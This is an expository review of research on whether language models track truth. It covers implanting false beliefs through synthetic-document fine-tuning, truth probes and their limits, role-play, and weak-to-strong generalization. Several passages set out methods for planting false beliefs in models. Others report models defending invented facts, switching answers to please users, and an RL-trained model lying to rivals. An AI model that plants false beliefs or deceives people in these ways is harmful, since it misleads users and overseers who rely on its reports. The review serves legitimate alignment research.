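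The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In most experiments they trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta with about 800 times as many parameters as the largest model in Krestnikov's main experiment.

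They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
| Earlier recent events | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Reports that they rejected it |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
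| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that conflicts with the claim |

"Belief" in this study means behaviour and internal activity like that which goes with ordinary knowledge. The researchers measured its depth in three ways.

One measure was generality, or whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. To test this with another false claim, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over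 four turns. The last measure used truth probes to test whether the model represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

Outside the egregious group, the implanted claims generally passed the first two kinds of test, with the model applying them in indirect tasks and keeping to them when challenged. When a critic said that a 52–48 vote in Kansas could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, the model defended the invented result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the original description. When the researchers only stated a claim in the prompt, the model used it in many tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A technique that edits facts directly in the network did even worse.

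Longer reasoning hardly helped a model reject the claims. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, which writes out a chain of thought, and encouraged it to look for contradictions over up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on the false 450°F. Newer models have had more training in long reasoning, so this result may not hold for them. Implanting the claims worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, and especially well in GPT-4.1, one of the most capable models in the study.

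The probe results were more mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the corresponding facts as false, except in the egregious group. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. However, the model doesn't necessarily reject a claim that a probe can identify as false. The invented documents used many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes seem to have relied partly on a feature that responds to how normal a statement sounds.

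### What makes a false claim hard to implant

All 24 claims were false, so falsehood can't explain why some took hold better than others. Plausibility explains much of the difference. Before implanting any claims, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each one. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the claims later took hold.

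Training could implant the egregious claims, but the resulting beliefs were brittle. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was more likely, models trained on egregious claims mostly chose the true one. Implanting these claims also required more varied documents. One such claim was that programmers commonly write comments telling reviewers to ignore the code below. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but trained for just as long, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%. The same cut had little effect on belief in more plausible claims.

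The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Models could recognise the warning when asked about it, but it again weakened belief only in the egregious claims, even when a longer version identified exactly which statements were false. Models did not come to believe a claim when they were trained on conversations in which the instructions called it false and told the model to pretend otherwise. They seem to have learned the claim as part of a role, and they dropped the claim when the instruction was removed.

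When the researchers pointed out known facts that conflicted with an implanted claim, models usually found a way to keep both, sometimes with little more than a remark that the matter was nuanced. Models did give up many of the claims when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true version. But a full account of the false version had a comparable effect on models that had never had the claim implanted. In both cases, the models' answers followed detailed, authoritative text in the prompt, whether or not it was true.

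In an appendix, the researchers tested which features of the documents most affected belief. They started with documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description of the false world, and contained obvious signs of automatic writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description, or having them state its content more directly, greatly increased belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

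All of these documents came from one description, so their agreement should have counted for no more than a single source. The model evidently didn't discount them, which is a problem for any theory in which models learn to allow for copying. But the experiment doesn't show that the model treated agreement as evidence. A document that contradicts the description trains the model on something other than the claim being tested, so removing contradictions also increases the amount of training on that claim.

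Paraphrases of the description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions about a claim, but varied documents worked much better for indirect questions. Apparently, training on a claim in many contexts connects it more thoroughly to the model's other knowledge, whether the claim is true or false.

For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use chatbots. Each set gave most users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves legitimately, or simply finishing a task. At most one of these accounts can be true, but copies of the same model each came to endorse the one they were trained on. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the two models tested, did so in all 240 responses. In the other, Qwen3-32B, a truth probe fitted before the training rated each copy's own account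 as more true than the others. Beliefs shifted even when the documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens.

### False claims in the prompt

Putting a claim in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and in *Believe It or Not* it produced shallow beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat any claim inside a special tag as something it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in the tag before each document. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged claims as false. Then they put new false claims in the tag and asked questions that depended on them.

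One such claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one of the questions was about the elevation of Canada's capital. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim and never mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate on new claims rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

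The training also changed the model's internal activations. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tagged claim was false. In the trained model they nearly disappeared, so false tagged claims looked like true ones on this measure. When the researchers put the same false claims in the prompt without the tag, the words were less prominent than in the original model, but they had not faded as much as they had with the tag.

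So the original model registered many of these claims as false, and training on other claims stopped it from doing so within the tag. The result fits the source-reliability account quite well, because the model learned to rely on claims in a particular part of the prompt whether or not they were true. It's less clear that the model learned to believe them. The trained model often gave way when a user twice insisted that it was wrong, and did so more readily than models trained on documents about the one claim in question. It held out least well on egregious claims and on claims about events after the training data.

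Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for following the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests it matched the rate from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. But the reward closely matched their measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from. They tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and they expect that it may be harder to instill beliefs in more capable models.

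Text other than false claims can also change what a model accepts when it appears in a prompt. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. They then put 100 other statements before the question and asked again. Some of these were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in a children's cartoon. Others were about things the researchers made up, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.

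They called their framework P-StaT, for "Perturbation Stability of Truth", and measured how many of the true statements that a model had first accepted it no longer called true. The median rates across models were:

| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names like those in fiction | 53% | 67% |
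| About fiction, both right and wrong | 27% | 34% |
| About fiction, right only | 17% | 29% |

A third set of questions, about what drugs treat, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. After a list of unfamiliar statements was added, models often stopped calling facts like the one about Surat true, and they did so more often than after a list of statements about familiar fiction. None of the added statements contradicted the fact about Surat, so a model can stop calling a true claim true even when nothing it has just read conflicts with it.

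Dies and colleagues link the difference to familiarity. Their checks make it unlikely that letter patterns alone explain it, although they could only estimate familiarity. A simpler interpretation is that the lists changed what kind of answer the model treated as appropriate. "Neither true nor false" is a reasonable answer to a statement about Norminsk, and a model that has just read 100 such statements may repeat that answer for the next one. This would also fit Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that Llama gave correct words a lower probability after false sentences.

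The statements that models withdrew followed patterns. For 15 of the 21 models, they included rare words, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". For 10, they included ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. Models seem to give up a claim more easily when it has less support in the training text, as they did in the experiments with invented documents.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test with truth probes, in which fewer than 8% of true statements changed classification. For this version, they retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and applied it to the model's activations for each statement. The small figure shows that relabelling made little difference to the probe. It doesn't show that the models went on believing the facts internally while saying otherwise, because the researchers didn't measure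 how the activations changed after the model had read the list.

### Falsehood or conflict

Krestnikov's models, trained from scratch, gave a consistent false rule as much probability as the true one. Llama had already learned a great deal, and it resisted some falsehoods but not others. The simplest explanation of both results is that models resist claims that conflict with what they have already learned, whether or not those claims are true.

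The claims about events after Llama's training data provide a useful check because the truth was often less plausible than the falsehood. The researchers had picked real events that tended to be surprising, such as rebels overthrowing the Assad regime in December 2024. The model had read no news of these events, and its existing knowledge made it prefer the false versions, in which nothing so dramatic happened. Even before any implanting, when the original model gave an answer, it often chose the false version. A model sensitive to truth as such would not have made this mistake, but no one would expect a model to know about an event that happened after its training.

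If this explanation is right, models should also resist true claims that conflict with their earlier training. Suppose a model had trained on text in which gravity followed an inverse cube law, with orbits, tides and satellite records all altered to match. It would presumably resist documents stating the inverse square law, just as Llama resisted the inverse cube law. Nobody has run this experiment on a large model, and altering every text consistently would be very hard. That difficulty is the best argument that conflict with earlier learning is a useful guide to truth in practice, since a false law of gravity contradicts far more text than a false account of one vote in Kansas.

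On the imitation account, the number of writers on each side determines how hard a claim is to implant, and far more writers have stated the inverse square law than have written about the vote. On the truth-tracking account, a claim should also be harder to implant if it has more consequences for other things the model has learned. The 24 claims don't show which explanation is right, because the facts with the most consequences are usually also the ones people have stated most often.

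## Whether the truth signals inside models mark truth or something close to it

Some of the experiments with invented documents used truth probes to check whether a model had absorbed an implanted claim. This assumes that the probes respond to truth, or at least to what the model treats as true. If they do, models contain something sensitive to truth, and Shanahan denied that a bare language model does. The imitation account could be right even then, since a model that represents the facts may still answer as its labellers would. But the probes may be responding to something other than truth, because a probe can use anything that separates the true statements in its training set from the false ones.

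### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers give a model a list of true and false statements and record the activations in one layer at the end of each sentence. The simplest kind of probe averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, 0), and only the first activation matters. A new statement counts as true if its first activation is above 2, the midpoint.

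Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes like this on Llama 2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". A probe trained and tested on statements about cities may have learned something about cities rather than truth, so they also tested each probe on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have little in common besides being true or false, so this was good evidence for a general signal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording alone was enough to tell true statements from false ones. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on the Spanish words, a classifier that used only the words was right 49% of the time, while the probes were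 right 97% of the time.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the signal affects what a model does. They asked the 13-billion-parameter model to label statements as true or false, and added $\theta$ to its activations for the false ones. With their best probe, this closed 85% of the gap between how the model labelled false and true statements. Subtracting $\theta$ from the activations for true statements closed 97% of the gap in the other direction.

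The truth signal comes from the model's training rather than from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and on a version of it with random parameters. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one.

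Negation is a harder test of whether a probe detects truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" join the same two closely associated names, but only the first is true. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could be detecting the association instead, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes failed on negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the failure through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative statements from the fourth layer onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers it scored close to 0 on negated ones, ranking nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers it worked on both.

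More capable models pass this test more often. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B, though they counted any score above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The signal is less general when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements about arithmetic, or about how many of five cities are in Germany, became separable only in later layers, and that transfer between tasks got worse as the number of steps grew.

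### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may also learn the labellers' mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with the constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each answer, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$, and training minimises

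$$\left[p_{\text{yes}}-(1-p_{\text{no}})\right]^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero. The right-hand term measures confidence. It adds a loss of 0.25 for that probe and is zero only when one version gets a probability of zero.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models give more wrong answers. This didn't affect most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

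Other things besides truth have this logical property. A probe that gives "Cats are mammals" a probability of 0 and its negation a probability of 1 also has zero loss. So does a probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest. Ten questions can be answered in 1,024 ways, all of which have zero loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that detects it is optimal. The proof doesn't show which property a real probe will learn, so they also ran experiments.

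In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and asked whether each was positive. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them instead learned to identify the final word perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use labels gave similar results.

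In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which was again random. The probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words matched, because the prompt contained Alice's verdict, "positive" or "negative", and later the answer under test. The result therefore doesn't show that the probes had found the model's representation of someone else's belief.

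In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because of a dislike of capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer about companies and the right answer about everything else.

Adding more logical requirements probably wouldn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues expect a capable model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because that helps it predict what they write. Each of these sets of beliefs can be logically consistent. Coherent errors cause the same problem in training.

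### Four properties that a probe might detect instead

Labels remove much of this freedom, but they still can't separate truth from a property that coincides with it throughout the training set. Four such properties matter most here:

| Property | Comparison that would expose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | True statements in unlikely words, false ones in likely words | "Paris is not in Japan" |
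| The model's own confidence | Wrong answers that the model stands by | Naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City |
| Approval by the current speaker | False claims that the speaker would accept, true ones the speaker would reject | Charles Darwin on the medium that carries light |
| Common human opinion | Popular misconceptions and the facts that contradict them | Sugar and hyperactivity |

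For simple facts, researchers have tested quite thoroughly whether truth probes detect only how likely the text is. In plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability Llama gives the text is 0.85. In negated ones it is −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark trained a comparison probe on text that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. It did well where truth and likelihood agreed, but worse than chance on some sets where they didn't. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities were 96% to 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish words, according to the figures in *How High Is 0.6?*. So likelihood can't be all that these probes detect. It remains unexplained why moving the model's activations along the likelihood direction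 also changed which statements it labelled as true.

The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide even to whether the event it describes is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared these probabilities for possible and impossible events. Models less often gave the possible event the higher probability when the impossible one was described with a word more closely related to the rest of the sentence.

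Impossibility is also different from falsehood. "Denver is in Vietnam" is false but could have been true, whereas no plane figure could be both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, 85 statements built from 17 philosophical cases, and asked it to label each as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It flagged something wrong in 93% of the problem statements but labelled only 41% of the coherent ones as coherent, for an average of 67%. A probe tested on cases not used to train it averaged 79%, while classifiers that used only length or wording got no more than 54%.

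The model's activations held more information about coherence than its answers did. The model usually erred by calling sensible statements paradoxes rather than by accepting nonsense. The sample is very small, and all the coherent statements were controls, so the probe may have detected some other feature of the controls. Lee didn't compare the coherence signal with a truth signal, so the study can't show whether a model represents falsehood and impossibility along separate directions.

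### What the model is committed to

Truth probes do much worse on a model's own answers. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that a model has the knowledge to correct. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, even though it correctly names a different city when asked separately where she was born. The researchers kept only wrong answers of this kind and let three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters continue writing. The best model took back only about a quarter of its mistakes.

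Probes trained on right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia were poor at telling the models' correct answers from their mistakes, but much better at predicting which answers a model would take back. When the researchers pushed activations towards "wrong" at the end of an answer, models took back more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, and they took back almost none when pushed the other way. In a set of school mathematics problems, pushing towards "wrong" at the point of a mistake led Llama to the correct final answer in 20% of cases.

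The probe's signal is closer to a judgment of the answer just given than to confidence in the usual sense, because Yang and Jia found that the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did. That judgment often contradicts what the same model says in another conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar over several turns of dialogue. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe trained on the opening turn and then left unchanged moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

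This result is awkward for the truth-tracking account. Clinton's birthplace is the same in both conversations, and the model has that information in both, but the signal changes. A probe that transfers from numbers to Spanish words may still be measuring how the model is treating a sentence at that moment, rather than whether the sentence is true.

### Whether the signal follows the speaker

For most of the statements used to train probes, the apparent writer would agree with whatever is true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated truth from the speaker's view by fine-tuning each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. When adding, for example, Bob makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so he accepts that 37 + 15 = 62.

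"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests this with models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where "true" and "what this speaker would say" give identical labels, and then tested on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The best probing method recovered 89% of the difference in scores between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. Results in later layers were less predictable. Contrast-consistent search recovered only 15% on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on both speakers at once, as one would expect from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with a different speaker named Alice.

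*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a truth probe can go wrong in later layers. The prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. With allies, the true digit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true digit could still be read from them.

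In Jayabahu's experiments, too, the probe trained on allies worked in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. Both studies are therefore consistent with the middle of the network holding something like the fact and the end holding the answer the model is about to give. However, the prompt stated the secret digit, so the probe may have found only a copy of it.

Pleasing a user seems to differ from playing Bob. Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and preferred another answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer, scoring about 0.55. Chat training seems partly responsible, since similar probes scored 0.74 in the base version of the model and 0.62 in the chat version.

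They also tested statements that came after an instruction to speak as a dishonest person, and counted the true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that detected only truth should have ranked these almost exactly backwards, and one that detected only obedience should have ranked them almost perfectly. The score was again about 0.55, which fits neither. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all of their datasets together, it did well on every one, so some direction in the activations works across all of them. But pushing the model's activations along this direction made its answers slightly worse, so the model may make little use of it.

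### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that plays a historical figure changes its internal assessment of that figure's beliefs or only its words. They used ten real people, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had Claude write 120 claims that are false today but that the character would have believed, and 120 false claims on similar subjects that the character would have rejected. One claim Darwin would have believed was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Since both sets are false, a probe that responds only to truth should treat them alike, whichever character the model is playing.

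The researchers induced the characters by describing them in the prompt, giving up to 32 biographical facts there, and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that teaches a model to prefer a character's answers to its own and to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they trained models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model endorse harmful views on other subjects.

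They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested behaviour. In one test, they made the model assert a false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
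|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on answers in character as Darwin, the model stayed in character 98% of the time, according to judges. But it usually gave up Darwin's errors under mild pressure, often without dropping the role. The same models defended 65% of true claims that people believed at the time, so they weren't giving way to every challenge. They defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected.

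The figures of 0.05 and 0.28 come from different sets of claims. The smaller one is for beliefs of the character's era, and the larger one is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Under emergent misalignment, neutral factual claims hardly moved, so the larger figure doesn't mean that the model had become more credulous in general. Some of the claims, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader, are also as much judgements of value as statements of fact. (The behavioural figures for emergent misalignment cover all 13 categories of claim that the researchers tested, not only those about atrocities.)

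Sturgeon and colleagues' results are also harder to interpret because they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Jayabahu showed that retraining alone can create differences. On one prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.080 and an unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on truthful conversations. At least for emergent misalignment, retraining does not explain the rise, because the original model's probe showed an equal or larger one.

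Prompting alone lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, true or false, but lowered them less for errors that the character would have believed. In Llama, much of this difference came from having biographical material in the prompt, whoever it described, which weakens the evidence that the signal partly follows the speaker's beliefs. The gap between these errors and other false claims grew by 0.88 on the probe's raw scale with 32 facts about the right character, by 0.67 with facts about other characters, and by 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character had the effect.

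The probe's scores were somewhat related to behaviour. Claims that scored one standard deviation above the average were defended about 27% of the time, and those one below it about 7%. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to coherence or to the likelihood of a statement rather than to belief. This matters for their comparison because a belief from Darwin's time usually sounds more plausible than a random falsehood. They do have evidence that the truth probe doesn't merely detect what the character would endorse. A separate probe told the believed errors from the rejected ones with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's.

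Together with the Alice and Bob experiments, this makes it unlikely that a model represents only what the current speaker would say. Something in the activations stays fairly steady when the speaker changes. But a model that only imitates many writers might also need something steady, as a starting point for working out what each writer would get wrong.

### Truth or common opinion

Common opinion is the hardest of the four properties to separate from truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Almost everyone who writes about Denver, for example, puts it in the right country. They acknowledged that their experiments therefore can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

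The role-playing study provides a partial test. Before the model took on any character, the truth probe gave an average raw score of 0.41 to claims that people of the era believed and that are still considered true. It gave −1.10 to the era's errors and −0.97 to matched falsehoods that people of the time would have rejected. So a claim didn't score higher just because many people had once believed it. But modern writers mostly mention the aether, for example, as a discarded theory, so a probe that detected modern opinion would give the same result.

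Farquhar and colleagues tested their methods on TruthfulQA, where popular opinion is often wrong. With a plain prompt, probes trained without labels were inaccurate on Chinchilla. They improved when the prompt introduced a professor who avoids common myths, or just asked for literal answers. This is consistent with a signal that depends on the kind of writer the prompt suggests, but the poor results may also be due to weak methods.

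The invented documents in *Believe It or Not* came closer to changing opinion without changing the facts, and for most claims the truth signal shifted to match the documents. This result fits both accounts, because the documents also supplied false evidence for the claims, which would have misled a model that learned about the world from text too.

A better comparison would use a claim that most writers get wrong but that other text in the training data contradicts, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. If a probe trained on uncontroversial facts rated that belief as false, it would be detecting more than majority opinion. It might still be detecting agreement with medical reviews, as the source-reliability account predicts. Ruling that out would require a claim that experts also got wrong, as they did about the cause of stomach ulcers in text from before 1975.

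## Whether truthfulness learned from human labels extends past what the labellers know

People can check a model's answers to some questions but not to others. Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed a way to test whether honesty learned on the checkable questions carries over to the rest. Researchers would train a model to answer honestly on questions they can check, then test it on questions they had treated as uncheckable but that someone else could mark.

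Christiano's example is a model pretrained on a lot of English and French text but few translations. Suppose English speakers with a dictionary and a grammar book can judge its answers about French grammar and the meanings of French words, but not about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. They train it on grammar and meaning, and bilingual speakers then mark its answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone in pretraining, because tone helps it predict the next word. A bad answer would therefore suggest that training on grammar and meaning hadn't taught the model to report what it had learned about tone.

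Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail, and suggested also rewarding answers for being plausible. For example, someone who can't judge tone can still tell that a translation of "en colère" doesn't answer a question about how the speaker feels. With enough such checks, including checks that answers agree with one another, a model would have to either tell the truth or invent things very convincingly, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. A commenter who put the chance of a negative result above 80% objected that coherent answers can still often be inaccurate. Christiano replied that a model needs a great deal of understanding to stay coherent under every check a person can think of, so few ways of answering would pass. Krestnikov's false algebra is an example of the coherent but inaccurate answers that worried the commenter, although it would have failed a check with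 actual numbers.

Christiano also pointed out a weakness in the French example. Honest explanations of French sentences are common in pretraining text, and convincing nonsense about them is rare, so a model could succeed by imitating language teachers. A better test would use a model that plays the video game StarCraft and explains its games without having read anything about StarCraft. The same doubt applies to most later experiments, because they use subjects that people have written about.

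Those experiments are mostly variations on the proposal. Joshi and colleagues held out a whole category of TruthfulQA, which is close to the original design, and still found a gain. Others have varied the difficulty of the questions, replaced the human labellers with a weaker model, or kept the coherence checks and dropped the labels.

### From easy questions to hard ones

One of Christiano's variations was to train a model on sentences at school reading level and test it on sentences at college level. Results from experiments of this type conflict. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions about as well as models trained on hard ones. In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that this held for reward models, which score answers, but not reliably for models that write answers.

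Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that part of the trouble was relying on people to say which questions are hard. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions, and fitted a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

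Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model has a 73% chance of answering correctly when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance when it is one unit below. The researchers sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes left a model worse than before.

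The measure agreed poorly with human ideas of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Its correlation with the number of steps was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

These results weaken the case for training on easy questions and relying on the answers to hard ones, but they provide little evidence about whether models track truth. A model may fail a hard question because it can't work out the answer, in which case it has no truth to report. Christiano's design avoided this problem by testing knowledge that the model already uses. Kordi and colleagues also used correct labels at every difficulty level, so their experiments could not distinguish imitation from truth-tracking.

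### Labels from a weaker model

To separate the two, labellers have to be wrong about something that the model could get right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a team at OpenAI arranged this by replacing people with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and then measured

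$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, or 75% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real practice, where students usually recovered only about 10%.

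The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a student is right 80% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 80% of the time. Then the student agrees with about 93% of the supervisor's correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

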